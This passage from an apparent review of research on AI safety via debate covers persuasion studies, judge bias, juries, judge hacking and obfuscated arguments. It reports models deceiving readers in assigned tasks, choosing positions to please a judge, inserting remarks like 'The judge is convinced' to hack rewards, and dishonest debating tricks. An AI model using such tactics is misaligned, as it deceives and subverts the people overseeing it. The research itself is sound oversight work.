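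The appendix describes three main attempts. In the first, GPT-4 served as both debater and judge on ten standard benchmarks, with nothing hidden from the judge. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than the best single-model method. The second attempt used graduate-level science questions, and the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively. In the third, GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, which did no better with the debates than without them.

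The author also hoped that someone would test whether accuracy rises with the debaters' ratings on other datasets. Kenton and colleagues later ran this test and found a clear trend on questions with a hidden article but not on other text questions. The finding that persuasion favors the truth may therefore depend on having quotes that the judge can trust. If so, it applies when persuasive debaters compete to find evidence, but not to every contest between them.

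### People and models as persuaders

Language models have improved greatly since those experiments, and researchers have compared them directly with people. In most of this work, a persuader talks to one reader and nobody argues the other side, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate.

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose their assigned answer.

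| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz taker chose the promoted answer when it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz taker chose the promoted answer when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change in accuracy from truthful persuasion | +12.2 points | +7.8 points |
| Change in accuracy from deceptive persuasion | −15.1 points | −7.8 points |

The last two rows compare these groups with people who took the quiz alone. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders both when telling the truth and when lying, but its advantage was about three times as large when lying. This may be partly because the human persuaders did so well with the truth that Claude had little room to beat them. Even so, the result differs from the one in New York, where GPT-4 was a much worse liar than the students.

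The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online workers, though, and they averaged 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Quiz takers could also rely on their own knowledge, whereas the New York judges knew nothing about the stories. In a second experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 was significantly better than people only at deception. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the first experiment and did not randomly assign participants to human or model persuaders.

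Claude's advantage also shrank as quiz takers gained experience. It was about 13 points more persuasive than human persuaders on the first question, but this lead fell by roughly one point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had confidently resisted one of its lies were less likely to follow its advice afterwards, but resisting a human persuader's lie had no such effect. Liu and colleagues infer that quiz takers learned to discount Claude's arguments once they had seen that it was unreliable. The New York judges had months of practice, so a model's advantage over students might be smaller with judges like them than with newcomers.

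In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger human persuaders. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Readers rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The researchers compared the changes in agreement with those after a chat about an unrelated topic.

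Randomly chosen online workers moved readers by 4.7 points, the top performers from a persuasion tournament among such workers by 7.2, and the AI systems by about 13. The elite debaters moved readers by 8.3 points, only about one point more than the top workers. This suggests that experience in competitive debating, which Michael and colleagues relied on when recruiting students, does not make people exceptionally persuasive to a reader. Competitive debaters also practice answering opponents, but this experiment did not test that skill.

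The AI systems won mainly by writing more and faster. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a second study, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching raised their effect by only one point, which was not statistically significant. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

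This is fairly good news for using students as stand-ins for AI debaters. Debate experiments limit the length of speeches, and judges read each exchange only once it is complete. Under such rules, even a recent model may be no more persuasive than a skilled person. If developers let AI debaters write as much as they like, the human results will be a much poorer guide to AI debate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasion depended more on the number of factual claims than on their accuracy. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when its replies were limited. Whether readers thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. An informed opponent could point out the false claims, but would struggle to answer 37 claims in a speech of ordinary length.

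Neither study had anyone argue for the other side, so neither shows whether AI systems would have the same advantage in a debate. The tournament results suggest that having an opponent matters a great deal, since selecting for persuasiveness made consultancy less accurate and debate more accurate. Liu and colleagues compared persuasion toward the truth with persuasion away from it, but Hackenburg and colleagues could not, because policy opinions have no answer key. A direct test of the third step would have students and a current model debate the same stories before the same judges, and none of these studies did that.

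### When a model believes the wrong answer

Copies of the same model are equally skilled, which gives AI debaters a clear advantage over students. Critics of adversarial court systems complain that the better lawyer can win regardless of the facts. Michael and colleagues note that having the same model argue both sides could remove this problem. In the New York debates, by contrast, a strong debater with the wrong answer might face a weaker one with the right answer.

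Even when debaters are equally skilled, a model may argue better for one answer than the other because it believes that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that debate experiments usually treat defending a wrong answer as lying. But a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer is not lying, and might argue for it as effectively as an honest opponent argues for the truth. A student who has just read a short story usually knows which answer is right, whereas an AI system arguing about a difficult scientific question could easily be mistaken.

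To separate belief from truth, the researchers used moral dilemmas and contested questions with no official answer. They asked four language models 300 of these, five times each, and then again in different words. They kept the 145 on which every model held the same position after the rewording, and treated a model's usual answer as its belief. The models then argued both for and against their own positions, and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

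The models were more persuasive to the judge when they argued for what they believed, both in debate and in consultancy. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to rate the one against the model's belief as better, especially in clarity and relevance. The models may have built their case more carefully when they argued for a position they didn't believe.

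Carro and colleagues see the first result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But there are two other possible explanations, neither of which requires that insincerity made an argument weaker. Language models learn from similar material, so the judge may have shared many of the debaters' moral views and preferred arguments for them. Some positions are also easier to defend, and the models may have believed those more often.

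If sincerity does help debaters, the judge would benefit when a model knows the truth and a copy of it has to argue for something else. But when the model is sincerely mistaken, the wrong answer would have the advantage. We can learn little about this second case from the New York experiment, because its debaters usually knew which answer was right.

Before some sessions, the researchers also described to a model a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that would appeal to this judge. A system that picks its answer to please the judge would not reveal its own view, even though the 2018 proposal relies on debaters choosing their answers freely. On questions of opinion, where no refutation is decisive, the threat of being refuted may be too weak to prevent this.

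### Dishonest strategies that nobody has found

Even if students and models were equally skilled on average, the human results would not show how well the best possible lie would work. The 2018 proposal concerns debaters that have learned to play as well as they can. The natural end point of such learning is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Michael and colleagues concede that debate might fail at equilibrium because of a strong dishonest strategy that their debaters never discovered or gave up on too soon. The judges' 84% accuracy would then partly reflect mistakes by the dishonest debaters.

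An average can hide this. Suppose that ordinary lies persuade the judge 16% of the time and one special kind of lie succeeds 70% of the time, but only one dishonest debater in a hundred thinks to use it. The average success rate is then 16.5%, barely higher than without the special lie. But training that rewards a model for winning would reinforce the special lie whenever the model happened to try it. The dishonest side's success rate could climb toward 70% unless the honest side learned how to respond.

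The New York experiment was also too small to find rare strategies reliably. If its 154 debates had been independent attempts, a lie that one debater in a hundred would think of would have had a 79% chance of appearing at least once, and a lie that one in a thousand would think of would have had a 14% chance. The true chances were probably lower, because the same nineteen people took part throughout. Even if such a lie had succeeded once, it would have been one of 24 wrong verdicts, with no evidence that it would work again.

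Reading the transcripts does not solve this problem. When an honest debater overlooks a useful passage, a researcher can find it in the story. To recognize that a dishonest debater missed an opportunity, the researcher has to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have rebutted it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They also analyzed errors only in debates that ended in wrong verdicts, so they could show how often honest debaters lost debates they could have won, but not how many of the 130 correct verdicts depended on a weak lie.

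Human debaters have discovered at least one troubling strategy, the obfuscated argument, which is a long false argument whose faulty step neither debater can point to. Dishonest debaters used it in earlier experiments at OpenAI, mostly on physics questions. Michael and colleagues did not find it to be a significant problem in debates about stories, but their debaters could settle many disputes with a quote, so dishonest debaters may have had less opportunity to use it.

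Other strategies may be available only to machines. The elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could see how the AI was beating them, but even after coaching they could not produce hundreds of words in a second. Word limits block that strategy, and experimenters know to impose them because the strategy is obvious. A subtler advantage might not appear in experiments with only human debaters.

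Current models are not an ideal substitute either. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their models tended to be honest and that it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. Michael and colleagues warn against using only debaters already trained to be helpful and honest, because successful lies might then appear only once models are much more capable, and honest debaters would have had no practice countering them. They recommend pushing debaters much harder to win, so that the dishonest side finds ways to lie successfully if any exist. They expect this to become practical only when AI systems can debate well.

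## Judges with prior opinions and judges under rhetorical pressure

A debate format that works for one group of judges may fail for another, because a lie wins only if the judge believes it. The fourth step of the inference depends on the New York judges resembling the people or models that would supervise AI systems. Those judges had almost no prior opinions and a great deal of practice. Judges in later experiments had less of both advantages and were much less accurate.

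### What was unusual about the New York judges

Because Michael and colleagues used obscure fiction, judges began nearly every debate close to 50% confident in each answer. This makes it easier to credit the debate for a correct verdict, but it removes a difficulty that real supervisors will often face. Someone who asks an AI system whether a vaccine is safe probably has an opinion already, and may find arguments convincing because they agree with that opinion. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether debate works despite this confirmation bias.

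The judges also had unusual training. They had been debaters too, so they knew from experience how a dishonest debater hides a passage or explains it away. The nineteen participants judged 413 sessions, including those with GPT-4, or about 22 each, and they learned the correct answer after every one. The researchers gave this feedback to get as close as they could to the best play people are capable of. They note that judges of real AI debates may not receive it. A developer could first train supervisors on questions with known answers, but some of what the supervisors learned might not carry over to real debates.

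This preparation may be one reason rhetoric caused few wrong verdicts in New York. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style for only 8% of the wrong verdicts in debates, or about two of 24. In another 13%, the judge had relied on superficial features of the debaters' behavior. Khan and colleagues found that their human judges differed less from one another in debates than in consultancies, so the choice of judge may also matter less in debate.

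Supervisors may have opinions about the adviser as well as the question. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, so neither group did better than the model alone. In another experiment, without debates, 106 freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

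### Judges with views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people who already had opinions. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks do. From 650 people, they selected as judges 34 whose views on the pandemic matched the scientific mainstream and 34 who were skeptical of it. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, and could cite relevant sources. Judges said whether the claim was true, took part in three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again.

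| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Each format had 448 sessions. Judges ended up ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01), the same difference as in New York.

The improvements reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, are how much higher final accuracy was in debate than in consultancy. Debate itself raised each group's accuracy by about seven points. In consultancy, by contrast, the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges somewhat more accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was not significant among skeptical judges (p = 0.2), and the difference in that advantage between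 the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.13).

People's general views were a weak guide to which judges were wrong. Before a debate, skeptics were only about two points less accurate than mainstream judges on the claims they saw, so most of them had few extra errors to correct. Judges' confidence in a wrong answer is more informative. They switched to the right answer in 61.5% of debates when their confidence was 40 or lower on a 100-point scale, but in only 33.3% when it was above 70. Judges above 70 switched in 41.9% of consultancies, though the difference from debates could easily be due to chance.

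Debate had a clearer advantage when confident judges started with the right answer. They abandoned it in 13.1% of debates and 26.7% of consultancies. An opponent therefore seems better at stopping a bad adviser from misleading a well-informed judge than at changing the mind of one who is firmly mistaken.

The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so their confidence was only slightly informative after debates and was misleading after consultancies. The New York judges' scores showed a similar problem.

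### Judges who know little about the subject

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues looked for questions on which people would have only weak opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten technical subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and "mirror" molecules. Each pair had one true claim and one false claim that fitted a broader misconception, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

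One pair of claims concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false claim was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The debater with the true claim pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Readers who have heard of Concorde can settle this immediately, but others must decide which debater is making things up.

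The participants first said which general view they held and which specific claim they believed. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, or questioned a single consultant. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
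| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

The study analyzed decisions by 507 people, but its main result comes from the 92 in the debate group. Their improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did, without making them more accurate.

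The result is weaker evidence for debate's advantage over consultancy than it appears in the table. People in the debate condition happened to start ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy, 57.6%, was nine points higher than in consultancy, but a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −6 to 24 points. Nor is 57.6% clearly above chance, since its interval is about 47% to 68%. Still, the result is in the same direction as those of the earlier experiments, and few people abandoned a correct answer after a debate.

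The gain also came largely from people who held the general misconception. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while accuracy among people with the correct general view rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant by itself. If the pattern is real, debate corrected many of the judges who held the misconception, but most of that group still answered incorrectly.

Several differences between the experiments could each account for part of the 26-point gap between 57.6% and New York's 84%, so the gap does not measure how much prior opinions hurt. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited similar numbers of people with correct and incorrect general views, and these judges began below 50%, while the New York judges began with no leaning. More importantly, the later experiment had no equivalent of the verified quote. The researchers neither hid nor provided a text that could settle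 the dispute, so a false statement about aviation history looked much like a true one. The debates also had a fixed length, and judges could not ask questions.

### Models with and without assigned opinions

A developer might want models to judge most debates because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues had several models judge debates on the same claims, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

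The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. This fits the difference between hidden-passage debates and debates in which the judge sees everything.

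To imitate judges with mistaken opinions, the researchers also instructed models to hold either the correct or the incorrect general view. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned view was correct (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when that view was wrong (13.1% to 8.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases, from 3.5% to 20.2% when its assigned view was wrong. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to stay true to their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction.

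Rahman and colleagues had more success with assigned opinions. GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates correctly 69.8% of the time without a profile and 78.5% of the time when given a participant's demographic details and beliefs, which the debaters could also see. The participants themselves were right 70.1% of the time. But GPT-4o with a participant's profile reached the same verdict as that person only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance, so such models may be useful judges but can't reliably replace tests of how people judge.

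### Style in debates about detective stories

Judges' prior opinions are one source of error. A debater can also try to cause errors through the way it argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people and four detective stories. Two AI debaters had the whole story and accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. The judge had not read the story and had to identify the culprit from the debate.

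This is very close to a hidden-passage debate, because the stories are fictional, the debaters know more than the judge, and the text has a definite answer. The main differences are that the judge could not ask questions or request more rounds, and that no software marked quotes as genuine. The researchers instead told the debaters not to invent facts. To make the questions difficult, they chose as the rival suspect the innocent character whom readers of the original mystery had most often suspected.

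Each debate had six turns. The debaters first described the events, then made their accusations and finally rebutted each other. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment:

- Anchoring uses the influence that early information has on later judgments.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer.
- Jargon makes it sound more expert.
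- Fallacies give it faulty reasoning that readers may not notice, such as a false choice between two options.

They applied each style to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. This let them separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

The styles shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. If a side would otherwise win half the time, it would win about 59% of the time when it used one of these styles and 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and there was no evidence that the effects differed. In the verbosity debates, the longer side also had an additional supporting reason, so the verbosity estimate may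 not reflect style alone.

If dishonest debaters in New York had gained an equally large advantage, measured in log-odds, and honest debaters had not responded, accuracy would have fallen from 84% to about 79%. That loss would be noticeable, but debate would still be well ahead of guessing.

The design makes it difficult to say how large the effect would be in practice. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six model judges toward the manipulated side and moved none away, and otherwise generated another version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge, not the average effect of jargon or length. This is less of a weakness if the concern is training, because a model that learns from verdicts also keeps whatever works.

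The other feature favored the manipulator. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original argument and could not point out a fallacy that the rewriting had introduced. Debate relies on the opponent to expose such fallacies. The experiment shows that people remain susceptible to style when they can read both sides, but it did not test whether a response to the manipulation would help them. It also had no consultancy condition, in which judges hear from only one adviser and might have been even easier to sway.

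In the experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The two groups were similar in size, so overall accuracy was about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects. The researchers attribute the difference to speaking order. But each story kept the same order throughout the experiment, so each order was tested on a different pair of stories, and some mysteries may have been harder than others.

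Judges who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. Only 30% correctly said which side was using a biased style, and those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. However, judges answered that question after giving their verdicts, and people may be more willing to find fault with a side they have already rejected.

The judges' explanations of their verdicts again suggest that checkable evidence helps. Judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on matters such as motive. In one story, a high school quarterback disappears, and his mother says she realized he was missing when she found his packed lunch still on the kitchen counter. But his friends had seen the lunch in his locker. A verified quote about the locker would contradict her account, however persuasively the other side wrote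 about her concern for her son. The link between physical evidence and accuracy is only a correlation, and it may arise because better judges tend to look for physical evidence.

| | New York stories | COVID-19 claims | Technical claims | Detective stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before debate | About 50% | 63% | 41% | Not measured |
| Accuracy after debate | 84% | 70% | 58% | About 52% |
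| Verified quotes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judge could ask questions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Extensive practice with feedback | Yes | No | No | No |

The questions and debaters also differed, so the table cannot show which condition mattered most. It does show that New York's 84% is a poor forecast for untrained people who cannot verify evidence. The detective stories are the most informative comparison because the task was so similar to New York's, yet accuracy was about 32 points lower.

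### Errors that a debater can aim for

Occasional random mistakes by a judge don't seriously threaten debate, because honest debaters still win more often. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater can learn to provoke them and win without being right, which is called judge hacking. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey compared this to finding a "bug" in the human judge and also considered bribery and coercion. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that models learned during training to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

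In a recursive debate, the two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a smaller claim until the judge can decide it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge can let the dishonest debater win such a debate. In their view, the important measure is how the judge performs on the worst claim that a debater can steer the argument toward, not on an average claim.

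The prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal illustrates the danger. Suppose the judge can test almost any number correctly but believes that 91 is prime, when it is actually 7 × 13. Alice wants to defend a total that is one too high. Each time she splits the range, she adds the extra prime to the half that contains 91 and gives the correct count for the other half. Bob can only challenge the false count, so each challenge brings them closer to 91. When they reach it, the judge declares it prime and Alice wins.

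Bob played perfectly, and the judge may have been wrong about only one number in a million. If researchers had tested the judge on random numbers, they would almost certainly have found no errors. But Alice can win every time, because she chooses which number the debate ends on.

Debates about stories give a dishonest debater less freedom because the question and both answers are fixed in advance, but a debater can still choose which scene or which meaning of a word to argue about. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they read twelve debates about common misconceptions in which a model judge had picked the wrong answer. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had successfully interpreted it to support its answer.

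High average accuracy therefore gives little protection against a debater that searches for judges' weaknesses. The detective-story experiment came closer to such a search than the New York debates did, but it tested only four kinds of weakness and did not adapt its arguments to individual judges.

### Juries and voting

Voudouris and his coauthors suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk. If one of three judges believes that 91 is prime and the other two know better, Alice loses a majority vote. She now has to find a number that at least two of them get wrong. Voting also helps with ordinary errors, provided that judges make them independently and are right more than half the time. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

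*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

so three independent judges with the New York judges' 84% accuracy would reach 93%. When *p* is below one half, voting makes matters worse, just as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggested that debate might with weak judges.

Carro and colleagues provide some of the first evidence on juries in debate. They formed the juries after the fact, sorting people who had read the same debate in one of three conditions into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy in any of their human conditions.

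Most of that increase came from the debate, not the voting. In the three conditions that supplied the groups, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after reading a debate. From 58.6%, the formula gives 62.8%, almost exactly what majority voting achieved. Voting seems to have added about four points, as expected from independent judges, but with only 72 groups the real benefit could be anything from nothing to more than ten points. Weighting votes by confidence changed the result in only two groups.

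Letting people talk to each other did not make them more accurate. In one condition, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. When people discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

Panels of models show why diversity among judges matters. When most members of a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 copies were told to hold the wrong view, voting preserved the majority's error, and seven judges did no better than three. Discussion made the copies conform. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

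Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the profiles explains the better results. Because the judges' mistaken opinions came from instructions, the results may not apply well to errors that models make on their own.

None of these juries faced a debater that was trying to exploit flaws in their judgment. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued for fixed, assigned claims, so the experiment measured average performance rather than the worst case that concerns Voudouris and his coauthors. A jury removes errors that only a few of its members make, but it can't correct an error that most of them share, such as mistaking 91 for a prime number.

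## From stories with an answer key to open-ended questions

The New York judges chose between two answers to a question that its writer had already settled. The fifth step of the inference assumes that debate would work as well on questions nobody has settled. Michael and colleagues see a resemblance between the two kinds of question, because the relevant material for both is far too large to fit into a debate. But judges of a QuALITY question also have several kinds of help that a person with an open question may not have.

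### What a QuALITY question supplies

The judge sees two answers and knows that one of them is correct. All the evidence is in one story, which both debaters have read. A few short passages are usually enough to settle the question. The correct answer is, by definition, the one the question writer marked. Everyone in the experiment knew how the questions had been written, so a judge who found a question ambiguous could consider what the writer probably had in mind.

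Suppose instead that a foundation asks an AI system whether a research plan is sound. To find out whether free school breakfasts improve exam results, the researchers would compare 60 schools that introduced them with 60 that did not.

This question has no fixed pair of answers. The plan could be sound, unsound, or sound only if a lottery decides which schools get the breakfasts. If each debater proposes its own diagnosis, both may be wrong, and the judge then picks the more convincing wrong answer. If at least one debater has the right answer in 70% of cases, and the judge finds it in 84% of those, the judge ends up with the right answer only 59% of the time. Julian Michael discussed this difficulty in his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* and said that researchers had not explored it enough. Having a right answer among the options can help a lot, as it did for the weak judges in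 the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

A judge can approve or reject a single answer instead of choosing between two, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The researchers in that project still needed tests and answer keys to check whether the judge had decided correctly.

The plan's soundness also depends on evidence outside its text, including how the schools came to offer breakfasts, what else changed in those years and how similar studies turned out. In a story debate, a judge can conclude that a passage doesn't exist if the debater who needs it fails to quote it. When the evidence could be anywhere, a debater's failure to cite it may only mean that neither debater has found it.

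A short quotation can still show that the plan has a serious flaw, such as using exam results from before the breakfasts began, but it cannot show that the plan has no serious flaws. Debate may therefore be better at exposing bad plans than at confirming good ones. The experiments with programs and grid puzzles are consistent with this, since critics there mainly reduced wrong approvals.

Finally, whether a plan is "sound" depends on what the foundation wants. A plan good enough for a cheap pilot may be much too weak to justify a national program. Michael and colleagues note that debaters answering a real user would have to know, infer or ask about the user's situation and goals, perhaps before committing to an answer. A debater could use this to manipulate the user, by talking them into a version of the question whose answer works against their interests.

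In his talk, Michael divided this problem into two gaps. People may fail to say what they want, and what they think they want may not be what they would want after reflection. A debate that reliably established facts would close neither gap. He proposed experiments in which an AI system helps people work out and restate their goals, then checks whether they still prefer the new version. He acknowledged that a manipulated person might prefer it too.

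A correct verdict can also leave the user with a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can establish the right proposition while steering how the judge interprets true evidence. The foundation might learn that its plan is sound but also come to believe, because of what the debaters emphasized, that breakfasts are the most promising thing to study. A QuALITY judge only has to pick an answer, so measuring accuracy misses this kind of harm.

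### Knowledge that resists quotation

Suppose one debater predicts that the breakfast study will fail because schools will stop returning their data after the first term. When asked for evidence, it can only reply that the study resembles the ones that failed among the thousands of school studies whose reports it has absorbed. The prediction may be excellent, but the pattern behind it is spread over so many cases that no single report supports it much, and the debater may not know which features of the study led to its prediction.

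In Michael and colleagues' debates, a few claims about the text could settle the question. Knowledge of very complex patterns, or of patterns learned from many examples, may not have such a short justification. Michael and colleagues list this kind of knowledge as an open problem, and their examples are expert intuition, knowledge of a language and practical know-how about specialized tasks. They think that powerful AI systems may have a lot of useful knowledge like this, and that supervisors may need other methods to extract it.

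The same concern appears in an earlier OpenAI project. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano distinguish between learning something by reasoning step by step, which debate is designed to check, and learning it by generalizing from data. They argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that supports that confidence and that a layperson could check at every step. The expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, and may trust them because they have worked before rather than because of any argument from simpler principles. In a later comment, Barnes said that debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge gained by finding patterns in data.

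Most theoretical work on debate, including the 2018 proposal, avoids the issue by assuming that a correct answer comes with a structure of claims and replies that a limited judge could check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that scalable oversight research should focus on learning instead.

The judge could get around this difficulty by looking at the debater's record. If the debater had correctly predicted the outcomes of 170 out of 200 earlier school studies, the judge could trust its next prediction without understanding it. But this only works when earlier cases have known outcomes and the new case resembles them.

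### The OpenAI physics debates

The best evidence about human debates without a source text comes from debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues organized at OpenAI in 2019, before the New York experiment. As they describe in *Writeup* (2020), they tried questions about hidden texts but settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because these require concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge.

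One puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. The puzzle needs little mathematics, but someone with only a vague idea of buoyancy can easily believe a wrong explanation.

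Like QuALITY questions, these puzzles have known answers and a short list of options, but they don't come with a text that contains the answer. The comparison with the New York project is therefore especially informative about that difference, although the projects also differed in other ways.

Barnes and colleagues first let debaters take turns writing up to 350 characters and planned to have many online workers judge the results. They worried that the workers would rush, so they switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. The team then stopped comparing averages and set a demanding target. Judges should need at most ten minutes of reading to be right more than 90% of the time, a higher rate than the New York judges' 84%, and dishonest answers should seem fundamentally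 disadvantaged.

The physics debaters who defended wrong answers had several ways to avoid defeat. They ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with questions of their own. Sometimes they broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements within that framework. They also exploited ambiguous words. In a version of the ice puzzle with an iceberg, one debater argued:

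- When the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases.
- If its displacement increases, the water spills over.

The first statement is true if "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice. The second is plausible if the phrase means the ice and the air together, but in that sense the displacement does not increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which statement the opponent attacked, and the opponent had only a few hundred characters to explain the trick.

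The team responded with stricter rules. Debaters had to divide their arguments into claims, and each round focused on one disputed claim. In cross-examination, a debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which would not know how the argument had developed since. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in for the copy. If the copy's explanation of "the iceberg" differed from the debater's, the judge would see the contradiction. This seemed to help with ambiguity, but the team then encountered arguments too large for either debater to check.

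### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal shows why obfuscated arguments are dangerous. Bob can expose Alice's false total because he always knows which half of the range she has miscounted. He can't do this when she makes an obfuscated argument, because he knows that she is wrong but can't locate the error.

Suppose that Alice claims that 8,633 is a prime number. It is actually 89 × 97, but imagine that neither debater can find this out. Both can, however, run a quick test that shows that a number has factors without revealing them, so they know that Alice is wrong. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. Alice therefore argues:

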